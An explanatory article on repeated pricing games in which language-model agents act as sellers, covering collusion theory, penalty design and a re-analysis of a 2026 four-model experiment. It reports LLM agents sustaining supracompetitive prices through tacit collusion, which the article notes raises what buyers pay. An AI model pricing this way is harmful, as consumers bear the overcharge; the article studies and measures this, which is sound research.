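# How penalties for aggressive pricing change cooperation among language-model agents in repeated games

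## Language models as sellers in repeated pricing games

A repeated pricing game is a simplified market in which a few sellers set prices round after round, and each can see what the others charged in earlier rounds. Economists use these games to study when competing firms keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Since the end of 2023, researchers have used language models as the sellers. A large language model (LLM) is a program that answers a written prompt with text. In these experiments, an LLM agent is a model acting as a player. Each round, the experimenters' software sends the model a prompt with the history of play, and often the model's own earlier notes, and takes the next action from its reply.

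Some of the experiments also penalize aggressive actions, which benefit one seller at its rivals' expense, and measure whether the agents then cooperate more. The standard example of an aggressive action is undercutting a rival's price. The word "cooperation" can mislead here, because sellers who cooperate keep prices high and their customers pay more.

Firms have begun to use language models in pricing, mostly with a person still involved. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, name Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools. On Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, a language model suggests prices to millions of individual sellers daily. Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LLP*, describe a system in which the seller accepts the suggested price with one click or changes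 it. The retail software vendor Revionics released a system in 2026 in which one agent looks for gaps between a shop's prices and its competitors', another models what closing them would earn, and another makes the price changes. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, cite vendors' blueprints for merchant agents that prepare price changes for an operator to approve.

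Full delegation also exists on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Andon Labs, its partner in the trial, later opened a real store in San Francisco where an AI agent decided the products, prices and opening hours, as the trade publication blooloop reported. Lawmakers have noticed the wider trend. Legislatures in at least 30 US states considered pricing bills in 2026, according to a count cited by Durbin and D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*. Much of the public argument concerns personalised prices. The pricing games address a separate worry, which is whether several sellers' agents will keep prices high together.

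### Competition in prices and in quantities

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's choices noticeably affect the others' profits. Economists model it in two main ways, named after two nineteenth-century French scholars.

In Bertrand competition, firms set prices and buyers decide how much to buy from each. Suppose two shops sell the same article, which costs each of them 1 to supply, and both charge 1.50. A shop that drops its price to 1.49 takes every customer. The other then has reason to go to 1.48, and the undercutting continues until both charge 1 and make no profit. This is the Nash price, at which no seller can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. When the goods are identical, the Nash price equals marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. When the goods differ somewhat in brand, location or taste, a price cut draws only some of the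 rival's customers, so the Nash price stays above marginal cost.

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take the whole output. The aggressive action is to produce more. Suppose the price equals 10 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to produce. Two firms that hold back to 2.25 units each sell at 5.50 and earn about 10.1 apiece. If one expands to 3.375 units, the price falls to 4.375, and the expanding firm earns 11.4 while the other earns 7.6. Once both respond in their own interest, they produce 3 units each, sell at 4 and earn 9 apiece. Restraining output in a Cournot market therefore makes buyers pay more, just as setting a high price does in a Bertrand market.

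### The standard market

Most of the pricing experiments with language models use the Bertrand market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), or one close to it. The sellers in that paper were Q-learning agents, an older kind of program that keeps a running score for every price in every situation and improves the scores by trial and error. Fish and colleagues kept the market but replaced these sellers with LLM agents, and *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) uses the same type of demand to compare both kinds of agent.

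Demand follows a logit formula, which turns prices into smooth market shares. In the version of Fish and colleagues, seller *i* with price *p<sub>i</sub>* sells

$$q_i = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(a_i - p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j - p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

units. Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the quality of the product, 2 for every seller. The parameter μ, set at 0.25, measures how different the products seem to buyers; as it shrinks towards zero the goods become perfect substitutes and the undercutting story of the two identical shops returns. The last term in the denominator, with *a*<sub>0</sub> = 0, stands for the outside option, which is to buy nothing. Each unit costs 1, so profit is (*p<sub>i</sub>* − 1) times *q<sub>i</sub>*. The factor of 100 only makes quantities look natural to a language model ("80.4 units" where the original would have 0.804). To get a feel for μ: a seller who charges 0.25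 less than its rival sells about 2.7 times as much.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives two benchmarks for a market with two sellers, the Nash price and the monopoly price. A seller that raises its price earns more on each unit but loses some buyers, and at the Nash price these effects balance. This happens when *p* = 1 + 0.25/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the seller's share of all potential buyers, which gives a price of about 1.473 and a share of 47 percent each. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. A single owner of both products loses nothing when a buyer moves from one to the other, so only buyers who leave the market count as lost. The condition becomes *p* = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2*s*), which gives a price of about 1.925 and a share of 36 percent each. If buyers did not have the outside option of buying from neither seller, as *Domination-Avoiding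 Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out, total demand would never fall and no finite price would maximise joint profit.

Any price above the Nash price is supracompetitive. To express how far above, Garra uses a collusion index based on prices:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{p} - p^{N}}{p^{M} - p^{N}}$$

where the bar marks the average price and the superscripts stand for Nash and monopoly. An average price of 1.73, for example, lies 0.257 above the Nash price, on a stretch of 0.452 between the two benchmarks, so the index is 0.57. A value of 0 means competitive pricing, 1 means monopoly pricing, and a negative value means that the sellers charge less than the Nash price.

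Calvano and colleagues compute their index from profits, which gives a different value from an index based on prices. If both sellers charge 1.73, each earns 31.2, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price and 33.7 at the monopoly price, so the profit-based index is 0.78. Profit changes little as the price nears the monopoly level, so sellers collect most of the gain from collusion well before they reach it. Two studies that both report an index of 0.7 may therefore describe quite different prices if one uses profits and the other uses prices.

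### Undercutting as defection

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom can cooperate or defect. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, yet both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. In the original story two prisoners can stay silent or inform on each other. The standard market has the same structure if each seller may choose only between the monopoly price and the Nash price. The demand formula gives these profits per round, with the first seller's profit first:

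| | Second seller holds 1.925 | Second seller cuts to 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **First seller holds 1.925** | 33.7 and 33.7 | 11.8 and 36.8 |
| **First seller cuts to 1.473** | 36.8 and 11.8 | 22.3 and 22.3 |

The cut raises a seller's profit from 33.7 to 36.8 if the rival holds its price, and from 11.8 to 22.3 if the rival also cuts. Both sellers therefore have reason to cut, but if both do, each earns 22.3 instead of the 33.7 they could have earned by holding. Holding the high price is the cooperative action, and undercutting is defection. The incentive to undercut is even stronger when sellers can choose from the full range of prices, because the best reply to a rival charging 1.925 is about 1.66, which earns 41.2.

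The table omits the buyers, who are not players but are harmed by the sellers' cooperation. When both sellers charge the Nash price, they sell about 94 units in total. At the monopoly price they sell 73, each for 0.45 more. By the usual measure for logit demand, moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price reduces consumer surplus by about 39 per round and raises the sellers' combined profit by about 23. The remaining 16 or so is lost because buyers make fewer purchases. The cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which agents chose the high price, so a higher rate in this game means more harm to buyers.

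### What repetition changes

In a single round, a seller does best by undercutting its rival. Repetition weakens this incentive because the rival can respond with low prices in later rounds. If the expected loss from that response outweighs the immediate gain, the seller is better off holding its price. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement because each expects a price cut to bring a response.

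This reasoning holds only if the end of the game is uncertain or distant. If both sellers know which round is the last, a price cut in that round can have no later consequences, so both will cut. They then have nothing to protect in the round before, so they will cut in that round too, and the same logic applies back to the first round. The prompt that Fish and colleagues wrote does not give the number of rounds. Bichler and colleagues stress that the theory shows which outcomes players could sustain, from the Nash price up to nearly the monopoly price, but does not predict which one a given set of programs will reach. Researchers run experiments to find that out.

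Calvano and colleagues tested whether the future mattered to their agents by varying the discount factor, the weight an agent puts on the next round's profit relative to this round's. At 0.95, the index based on profits was above 80 percent. At 0.35, it fell to 16 percent, and the coarse grid of permitted prices could alone account for up to 12 of those 16 points. Agents with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish rivals, also made only modest gains.

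Such checks matter because a high price alone does not establish collusion as economists define it. Calvano and colleagues recall an earlier Cournot study by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning agents produced less than the Nash quantity. The agents produced even less when they were short-sighted and had no memory, although no threat of punishment could have restrained them under those conditions. They may just have failed to learn the profitable move. Similarly, a language model that charges a high price might be cooperating, avoiding retaliation or merely pricing badly.

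### One round of an experiment

Studies now usually follow the design of Fish and colleagues. One run lasts 300 rounds, and in each round the software prompts each seller's agent separately.

The prompt begins with an instruction to set prices that "maximize the user's profit in the long run", followed by a sentence or two on how to do so. The experimenters vary these sentences, which turned out to affect prices. The prompt then gives the cost of a unit and the price above which no customer would buy. Next come two short files that the model wrote in the previous round, one for plans and one for insights, and a table of up to the last 100 rounds showing the agent's price, the competitor's price, and the agent's sales and profit. The model replies with its observations, then new text for both files, then its price. After both agents have set their prices, the software uses the demand formula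 to calculate sales and profits and adds a line to each agent's table.

The agents never receive the demand formula. They cannot send each other messages, and the prompt does not reveal that the competitor is a program. The experimenters also vary the currency scale in case a model treats small and large numbers differently, so the same market may have a Nash price of 1.47, 4.71 or 14.73.

A sample prompt shows the information an agent receives. In round 4, the agent charged 1.75 against its rival's 2.50, sold 70.54 units and made a profit of 52.90. By round 9, both sellers charged 1.80, and the agent's profit was 32.66. Its notes recommended staying 0.25 to 0.50 below the competitor. The high profit came from undercutting, but the rival's price fell over the same rounds. The agent must infer from a few rows of figures whether the rival was responding to the cuts.

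The notes affect the model's pricing. Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 as a lone seller and, in some runs, erased one or both of its note files between rounds. It settled on the monopoly price in all 12 runs with both files intact, and in 6 of 12 with both erased. Erasing only one file made almost no difference.

At typical settings, the Q-learning agents of Calvano and colleagues needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, too many to be practical for a shop. An LLM agent arrives already trained and sets plausible prices within a few rounds. Besides agents on the usual template, Bichler and colleagues tested agents that receive a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, issue a set of probabilities from which software draws the prices. These agents moved towards competitive prices when they played each other, while agents on the usual template kept prices high. Findings from the template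 may therefore not apply to a firm that uses its model differently to set prices.

### Who attaches the cost

In repeated pricing games, a penalty for aggressive pricing can come from the rules of the game, a regulator, rivals, or peers who pay to punish.

The simplest penalty is a rule under which the designer deducts a fixed amount each time an agent takes a given action, whatever the other sellers do. A regulator inside the game can also consider conduct over time. Garra built one that watches for prices above the Nash level and subtracts expected damages, which equal the chance of detection multiplied by the overcharge a seller has accumulated so far.

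Rivals punish a seller's price cut by cutting their own prices, which reduces that seller's profit through the demand formula rather than by a direct deduction. When both sellers' prices fall to 1.473 in such a price war, each earns about 11 less per round than at the monopoly price, including the one who retaliated. Buyers pay less until the price war ends. In peer punishment, which researchers study mostly outside markets, one player gives up some of its own payoff to directly reduce another's. Researchers usually study it in a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot that benefits the whole group, and the player punished is typically one who contributes little.

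A language model can also learn of these costs in different ways. A rule may be stated in the prompt, where the model can read it before acting. Garra kept the regulator hidden, so the agents saw only a lower profit figure in their tables. In a separate treatment, Garra added a warning about an antitrust regulator to the prompt but left profits unchanged. A price war appears in the competitor's column as well as in the agent's own profit. An agent may respond to a written warning but miss an unannounced deduction, or the reverse, even if the sums at stake are equal.

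A penalty's effect also depends on which price it applies to. A charge on undercutting lowers the profits from doing so (36.8 and 22.3 in the table), which makes holding the high price more attractive. Expected damages on overcharges lower the profits from the high price (33.7 and 11.8) and push sellers towards undercutting. Both can be called penalties for bad conduct. A law against selling below cost would be an example of the first, and a fine for price fixing an example of the second. If the amounts are large enough to change what a seller does, the two have opposite effects on buyers.

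## What a charge on price cutting, or on high prices, should do in theory

Whether a charge changes what a seller does depends on the payoffs in a single round and the weight the seller gives to later rounds. In the usual notation for the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects alone gets T (temptation), and a player who cooperates alone gets S (the sucker's payoff). Each player gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S. In a market with one high and one low price, R is the profit from a shared high price and P the profit from a shared low one. A common choice of values is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer (2026) call canonical in *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation*.

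With a discount factor of δ, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ now. In laboratory games with people, δ is usually the probability that another round follows. Both interpretations give a player who maximises expected earnings the same incentives.

### The threshold without a charge

Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect for ever. Game theorists call this rule the grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects earns T once and P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

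$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. It equals the immediate gain from defecting, T − R, divided by the sum of that gain and the loss in each later round, R − P. With the canonical payoffs it is 2/4, or 0.5.

Economists use the same threshold to judge how easily a market could sustain collusion, because a lower threshold means that less patient sellers could keep prices high. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) calculate it for sellers of identical goods in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. Two colluding sellers each earn half the monopoly profit. If one cuts its price, it captures all of that profit for one round, and neither earns anything afterwards, so the threshold is again 1/2. With *n* sellers it is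 1 − 1/*n*, so a third seller raises it to about 0.67.

In the standard two-seller pricing market, the threshold discount factor is 3.1/14.5, or 0.21, if each seller can charge only the monopoly or the Nash price. If the seller who cuts can pick the most profitable price, the one-round gain rises from 3.1 to 7.5 and the threshold to about 0.40. Calvano and colleagues found weak collusion at a discount factor of 0.35. This fits the higher threshold only roughly, because sellers that impatient could still sustain a price somewhat below the monopoly level.

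### A charge on price cutting

Now let the rules deduct a flat charge *f* every time a player defects. T becomes T − *f* and P becomes P − *f*, while R and S stay as they were. The condition for cooperation becomes

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-f-R}{T-P}.$$

With *f* = 1 the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because the charge shrinks the gain from the first cut and makes the price war that follows more expensive. If the charge applied to the first cut but not to the retaliation, the threshold would fall only to 0.33.

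A larger charge can sustain cooperation even among players who put no weight on future rounds. If *f* exceeds T − R, undercutting a rival who holds the high price earns less than holding it too. If *f* also exceeds P − S, cutting earns less than holding the high price even when the rival cuts. Cooperation is then dominant, meaning that it earns more in the current round whatever the other player does. Such a charge works even in a round that everyone knows is the last, when the threat of retaliation has no effect. With the canonical payoffs, dominance requires a charge above 2, so a charge of five points would be more than twice what is needed.

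When *f* is between 1 and 2, the formula is only approximate. A player facing a defector would rather cooperate and get 0 than defect and get less than 0, so the threat to defect for ever is no longer credible. Players would need another punishment, such as one in which the original defector cooperates from then on while the other defects. At *f* = 1.5, this gives a threshold of 0.14, slightly above the formula's 0.125.

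The pricing market works differently because its two gaps are in the opposite order. Undercutting a rival who holds the monopoly price gains 3.1, but matching a rival who has already cut gains 10.5. If the charge on the low price is 5, for example, a seller should do whatever it expects its rival to do. Holding the monopoly price becomes the dominant choice only if the charge exceeds 10.5, almost a third of a seller's profit at that price.

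These amounts assume that the charge always falls on the right player. Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer study the mirror image, a bonus that a government pays to cooperators, and allow for mistakes. If a share *x* of the other players cooperate and the government identifies each player's action correctly with probability *q*, the smallest bonus that makes cooperation worthwhile is, per encounter,

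$$b = \frac{x\,(T-R) + (1-x)\,(P-S)}{2q-1}.$$

Under the canonical payoffs, if cooperators are identified perfectly, the bonus needed to offset the gain from defecting ranges from 1 when nobody else cooperates to 2 when everybody does. If identification is 75 percent accurate, the required bonus doubles because some bonuses go to defectors. The same calculation applies to a charge that falls on defectors 75 percent of the time and on cooperators 25 percent of the time.

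### A charge on high prices

Suppose instead that an authority imposes an expected charge *g* on each player whenever both cooperate, and that a lone defector escapes it. R becomes R − *g*, and the condition becomes

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R+g}{T-P}.$$

With *g* = 1, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The same fine of 1 therefore promotes collusion or breaks it, depending on which action it penalizes. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.4 could sustain the high price only if price cuts were fined. If shared high prices were fined instead, two sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 could no longer sustain the high price, as they could with no fine.

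At *g* = R − P, which is 2 here, the threshold reaches 1, and no pair of sellers who discount the future at all can sustain the high price. Antitrust analysts know this as a deterrence condition. In a study of fines for language models in a Cournot market, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write it as

$$pS \;\ge\; \Delta\pi,$$

where *p* is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the sanction (no longer the sucker's payoff) and Δπ is the profit per round from colluding minus the profit from competing. The expected charge *pS* is *g*, and Δπ is R − P.

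Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the condition sufficient, and the threshold formula shows why it is not necessary. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.9 give up the shared high price once *g* exceeds 1.6, and sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 do so once *g* exceeds 0.4. Harrington (2014), in *Penalties and the deterrence of unlawful collusion*, makes the same distinction between making collusion unprofitable and making it unstable. A fine makes collusion unprofitable only if it exceeds the gain divided by the chance of detection. Estimates from convicted cartels put that chance at 0.13 to 0.17 a year, so the fine would have to be roughly six to eight times the yearly gain. A smaller penalty is enough to make collusion unstable, and in Harrington's model, damages that grow with the life of the cartel do this at a much lower rate than a fixed fine.

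The assumption that a lone defector escapes the charge is generous to price cutters. Engilbertsson, Onderstal and Treuren (2025) point out in *How the design of cartel fines affects prices* that neither the United States nor the European Union reduces the fine for a firm that cheated on its cartel. If a defector also pays *g* in the round of the cut, the threshold becomes (T − R)/(T − P − *g*). When *g* = 1, the threshold is 0.67, so the charge has a weaker effect than when the defector escapes it and the threshold is 0.75. The threshold still reaches 1 at *g* = R − P.

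A fine proportional to profit can leave the threshold unchanged. In the model of Engilbertsson and colleagues, three sellers of identical goods share a market, and one that undercuts the others triples both its profit and its expected fine. If cartels always re-form after detection, the threshold stays at 2/3 whatever the chance of being caught. A fine based on the overcharge, the gap between the cartel price and the competitive price, hardly changes when a firm undercuts slightly. Undercutting then triples profit while the fine stays about the same, so it becomes more attractive and the threshold rises.

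Sellers might also avoid the charge by taking turns. If only a *shared* high price triggers it, one seller can keep its price high while the other cuts, and they can swap in the next round. With the canonical payoffs, each then averages 2.5 a round, compared with 2 from a shared high price after a charge of 1, and they can sustain the pattern at any discount factor of 0.25 or more. In the pricing market, taking turns earns only 24.3 a round, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price, and requires a higher discount factor of about 0.72 or more.

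A fine aimed at high prices can even discipline price cutters, if cutting makes the fine more likely. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, note that cartels could use the threat of a regulatory crackdown to keep their members in line. Some human players did something similar in an experiment by Le Coq, Spagnolo and colleagues, in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*. Without leniency for those who reported a cartel, enforcement reduced the number of cartels but raised the prices that cartels charged, because participants used the fines to punish one another, which turned part of *g* into *f* in the formulas.

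### Why a threshold is not a prediction

A discount factor above the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, the best reply is to defect in every round, however patient the players are. Constant defection is therefore also an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

There are usually many more equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version of the folk theorem for players who discount the future. If two players are sufficiently patient, every feasible pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest average the other can force on it. With the canonical payoffs that minimum is 1, because a player can always defect and get at least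 P. Two patient players could both cooperate and average 3, or one could cooperate in every round and the other in every second round, for averages of 1.5 and 4.

The proof constructs a punishment. Players follow an agreed pattern until someone departs from it. Both players then play the actions that hold down the opponent's payoff for a set number of rounds, and then return to the pattern. If a player refuses to take part in the punishment, it starts again. If players value future payoffs enough, the loss from being punished outweighs any gain from a single departure. The argument does not depend on which pattern the players follow, so it supports nearly all of them.

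The two charges therefore differ in what they guarantee. If the charge on shared high prices is large enough, steady joint pricing is no longer an equilibrium. A moderate charge on price cuts makes joint pricing an equilibrium for less patient sellers, but mutual defection remains one too. With the canonical payoffs, mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round until *f* exceeds 1. A designer who sets *f* at 0.5 makes cooperation easier to sustain but still cannot predict whether it will occur. Ivaldi and colleagues concede the same limit for real industries.

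### How people play these games

Experiments with people narrow the range. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 participants made 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. In most of the experiments, a random draw after each round decided whether the game went on. When a game ended, participants started another with a new partner, so they could learn from one game to the next.

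The threshold affects whether people cooperate, especially once they have experience. In the opening round of their first game, 51 percent cooperated where cooperation could be an equilibrium and 34 percent where it could not. By the seventh game, the figures were 49 and 14 percent. The gap grew because cooperation fell sharply where it could not be an equilibrium.

The effect of δ also grows with practice. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from 0.105 to 0.895 increases first-round cooperation by about 14 percentage points in the first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. Early experiments therefore understated the importance of repetition, because people played only one repeated game per treatment.

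Still, about half of the experienced players defected immediately in games where cooperation was sustainable, and the rate varied widely between treatments. When δ was 0.875 and players had little to gain from defecting, 86 percent cooperated. Hardly anyone cooperated in a treatment where δ was 0.75 and a player who cooperated alone faced a very large loss, although cooperation was an equilibrium there too.

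That loss, P − S, does not appear in the critical discount factor, which assumes that each player is sure of the other's strategy. Real players are not sure. A stricter test asks whether cooperation is risk dominant: would a player choose the grim trigger if the other were equally likely to use the grim trigger or to defect in every round? The answer is yes when

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{(T-R)+(P-S)}{T-S},$$

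which is 0.6 with the canonical payoffs. In the seventh game, 56 percent of people cooperated at the start where cooperation passed this test and 16 percent where it did not. Passing was no guarantee either, and cooperation rates were high only where the parameters cleared the bar by a wide margin.

Both charges look stronger by this measure. For the canonical game at δ = 0.75, the table gives the belief a player needs, which is the smallest probability of facing a grim-trigger player at which cooperating is worth the risk. The last column comes from putting each set of payoffs into the equation that Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated for the seventh game.

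| | T, R, P, S after the charge | Critical δ | Risk dominant from | Belief needed at δ = 0.75 | Estimated opening cooperation at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 20% | 56% |
| *f* = 1 on each defection | 4, 3, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | none | 68% |
| *g* = 1 on mutual cooperation | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 100% | 26% |

At this discount factor, cooperation is an equilibrium in all three games, but barely so in the last, where a player would have to be certain that the other intended to cooperate. The estimated rates are a rough guide because the participants faced different payoffs, with nothing labelled a fine or a penalty, and the game with *g* = 1 has a slightly stronger temptation to defect than any in the data.

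People also use strategies like those in the theory. Always defecting, the grim trigger and tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) accounted for most strategies in 15 of the 17 treatments where researchers estimated or elicited them. Unconditional cooperation was rare. In one experiment at δ = 0.75, where participants wrote down their strategies, the share who chose always to defect was 47 percent when the temptation to defect was large and 12 percent when it was small, while the share who chose the grim trigger was 10 percent and 35 percent, respectively. The payoffs thus changed how many people were willing to start cooperating under threat of retaliation, and *f* and *g* should affect cooperation in the same way.

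Thresholds predict behaviour less well when players can talk. Engilbertsson and colleagues had 279 participants set prices in groups of three, where they could form a cartel and discuss prices in a chat window. In theory, fines based on the overcharge should have made cartels harder to sustain than fines based on profit or revenue, yet cartels were about as common under all three. The type of fine did affect cartel prices, which were lowest when the fine depended on the overcharge and highest when it depended on revenue. The standard language-model experiments rule out messages, so the surveyed games without communication are the closer comparison.

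## Four models in one market with a fixed charge on each aggressive move

*Will Regulation Break the Algorithmic Cartel?* (Stanomir, Badiu and Chicu, 2026), from the Bucharest University of Economic Studies, reports the most direct test of a flat charge on language-model sellers. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 competed in one simulated oligopoly for 1,000 rounds. In the final phase, a model lost five points each time it made the aggressive move.

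Under the charge, GPT-4o mini and Claude cooperated most of the time and lost points, while DeepSeek and Gemini stayed mostly aggressive and gained points. Stanomir and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that regulation can break up a cartel of pricing algorithms, because the charge fell on price cutting in a market where hardly any model was cooperating.

### The rules of the game

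In each round, all four models chose at the same time between two options. Option A was the cooperative action, which the paper describes as supporting market stability. Option B was the aggressive action, an attempt to gain an advantage through lower prices. The models did not name prices, and there were no simulated customers. The software converted the four choices directly into points.

A seller's payoff depends on *k*, the number of sellers who choose B in that round. In the baseline phase, each seller earned 10 if nobody chose B, and a seller who was alone in choosing B earned 25. As more sellers chose B, its payoff fell according to the formula

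$$P(B \mid k) = 25 \cdot e^{-\lambda (k-1)}$$

where λ determines how fast the advantage shrinks. The paper does not give its value. If λ were 1, B would pay 25 to a single aggressor, 9.2 each to two, 3.4 each to three and 1.2 each to four. Choosing A paid less than 10 as soon as anyone else chose B, but the paper does not state how much less.

The second phase, contraction, represented an economic crisis. It halved the basic payoffs and added a loss, which the paper calls bankruptcy, when sellers were aggressive together. The third phase, conformity, imitated network effects, where a product is worth more because others use it. A model received a reward for making the same choice as most of the others and a severe penalty for being the only one to differ. These rules did not in themselves favour A or B.

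The last phase, regulation, restored the standard rewards and deducted five points for every B choice, regardless of what the other sellers did.

All four models received the same system prompt, the instructions that precede the rest of the input. The prompt described each model as an autonomous decision-maker that should maximise its cumulative outcome. Stanomir and colleagues kept the wording neutral so that choices would reflect the payoffs rather than the tone of the request. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, to 0.6 throughout.

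The researchers also gave each model feedback on its standing relative to the other three, to encourage different strategies. The usual template for pricing experiments has no such ranking. A ranking may discourage cooperation, because a seller who chooses A earns less than any seller who chooses B in the same round. A round in which everyone earns 10 is better than one in which everyone earns 2 if a model's goal is to maximize its points, but not if its only goal is to finish first. With that second goal, a model should never choose A while a rival might choose B.

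Experiments with people and language models suggest that such comparisons matter. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, varied what participants knew about their market and their rivals. Some participants imitated successful rivals when they had the information to do so, which made markets more competitive. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, asked eight language models to choose among four ways of allocating points to themselves and a peer. The models could revise their choice after learning whether they were ahead or behind, and again after seeing the peer's choice. In one exchange, Qwen-3-30B gave up four of its own points to lower an aggressive opponent's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, earlier relatives of two of the sellers in the Bucharest market, kept choosing the same option whatever they learned. The effect of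 a ranking may therefore differ between models, and Stanomir and colleagues did not run a version without a ranking.

### Choices and points in each phase

The table gives the share of rounds in which each model chose A, followed by its average points per round. The last row gives the overall cooperation rate and the total points.

| Phase | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
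|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.67%; 2.103 | 0.33%; 2.153 | 28.33%; −2.047 | 0.67%; 2.103 |
| Contraction | 51.00%; 0.407 | 61.67%; −1.367 | 50.67%; −0.267 | 48.67%; 0.400 |
| Conformity | 3.50%; 4.390 | 1.00%; 4.690 | 3.50%; 4.390 | 42.00%; −3.110 |
| Regulation | 91.00%; −4.795 | 66.00%; −2.225 | 17.00%; 2.885 | 15.50%; 3.175 |
| Whole run | 34.4%; 672 | 32.0%; 729 | 27.8%; 761 | 26.3%; 764 |

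In the baseline phase, three of the models chose B almost every time and earned about 2 points a round, although each would have earned 10 if all four had chosen A. DeepSeek chose A in 28 percent of rounds and lost points on average because the other three rarely chose A.

All four models cooperated in about half the rounds of the contraction phase. Bankruptcy also penalizes aggression, but only when other sellers are aggressive too. Such a rule can create a game of chicken, in which each player does best by attacking when the others hold back and holding back when they attack. The timing of A choices then matters as well as their number. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek cooperated almost equally often in this phase, yet one averaged a gain of 0.407 and the other a loss of 0.267.

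DeepSeek and Gemini thus responded to the threat of bankruptcy but later mostly ignored the flat charge. A penalty that depends on rivals' aggression may work better than a fixed one, but this experiment is not enough to tell, because the contraction phase also halved the basic payoffs and the paper does not give the size of the bankruptcy loss.

In the conformity phase, GPT-4o mini, Claude and DeepSeek settled on B and earned more than 4 points a round. Gemini chose A in 42 percent of rounds and lost more than 3 points a round. The other three models would also have been rewarded for agreeing on A, so their choice of B may have been a habit from the baseline phase. Agreement in this phase is therefore weak evidence that the sellers were willing to keep prices high.

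Under the charge, the cooperation rate rose from the baseline by about 90 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 66 for Claude and 15 for Gemini, but fell by 11 for DeepSeek. The two models that cooperated most lost points on average, and the two that cooperated least earned about 3 points a round.

Stanomir and colleagues also observe that models that cooperated more earned less over the whole run. The totals do fall in that order, largely because the game's rules make B, the aggressive move, earn more than A, the cooperative move, within a round. This result doesn't show that cooperation is bad for sellers as a group.

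### Was the charge large enough?

The paper reports averages and totals, but not the length of each phase or the complete payoffs. The calculations below are not in the paper, but they can be made from its tables.

With phase lengths of 300, 300, 200 and 200 rounds, the points from the four phases add up to every model's published total. For GPT-4o mini, the phases contribute 631, 122, 878 and −959 points, for a total of 672. The same lengths also reproduce the overall cooperation rates.

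The percentages can then be turned into numbers of choices. In the baseline phase, Claude chose A once and earned 646 points. GPT-4o mini and Gemini each chose A twice and earned 631. DeepSeek chose A 85 times and lost 614. All four results fit the same equation exactly:

$$\text{baseline total} = 661 - 15 \times \text{number of A choices}$$

Since the models played the same rounds, a B choice evidently earned 15 points more than an A choice in the same round.

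In the regulation phase, each B choice carried a five-point charge. Adding those points back to the models' scores gives their market earnings before charges.

| Regulation phase, 200 rounds | A choices | B choices | Points before charges | Charges paid | Final points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 182 | 18 | −869 | 90 | −959 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 132 | 68 | −105 | 340 | −445 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34 | 166 | 1,407 | 830 | 577 |
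| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 31 | 169 | 1,480 | 845 | 635 |

GPT-4o mini chose A 148 more times than DeepSeek and finished the phase 1,536 points behind it, or 10.4 points for each extra A choice. The same calculation for Claude and Gemini gives 10.7 points. So even after the charge, a B choice earned about 10 points more than an A choice in the same round. The charge removed only about a third of B's original advantage.

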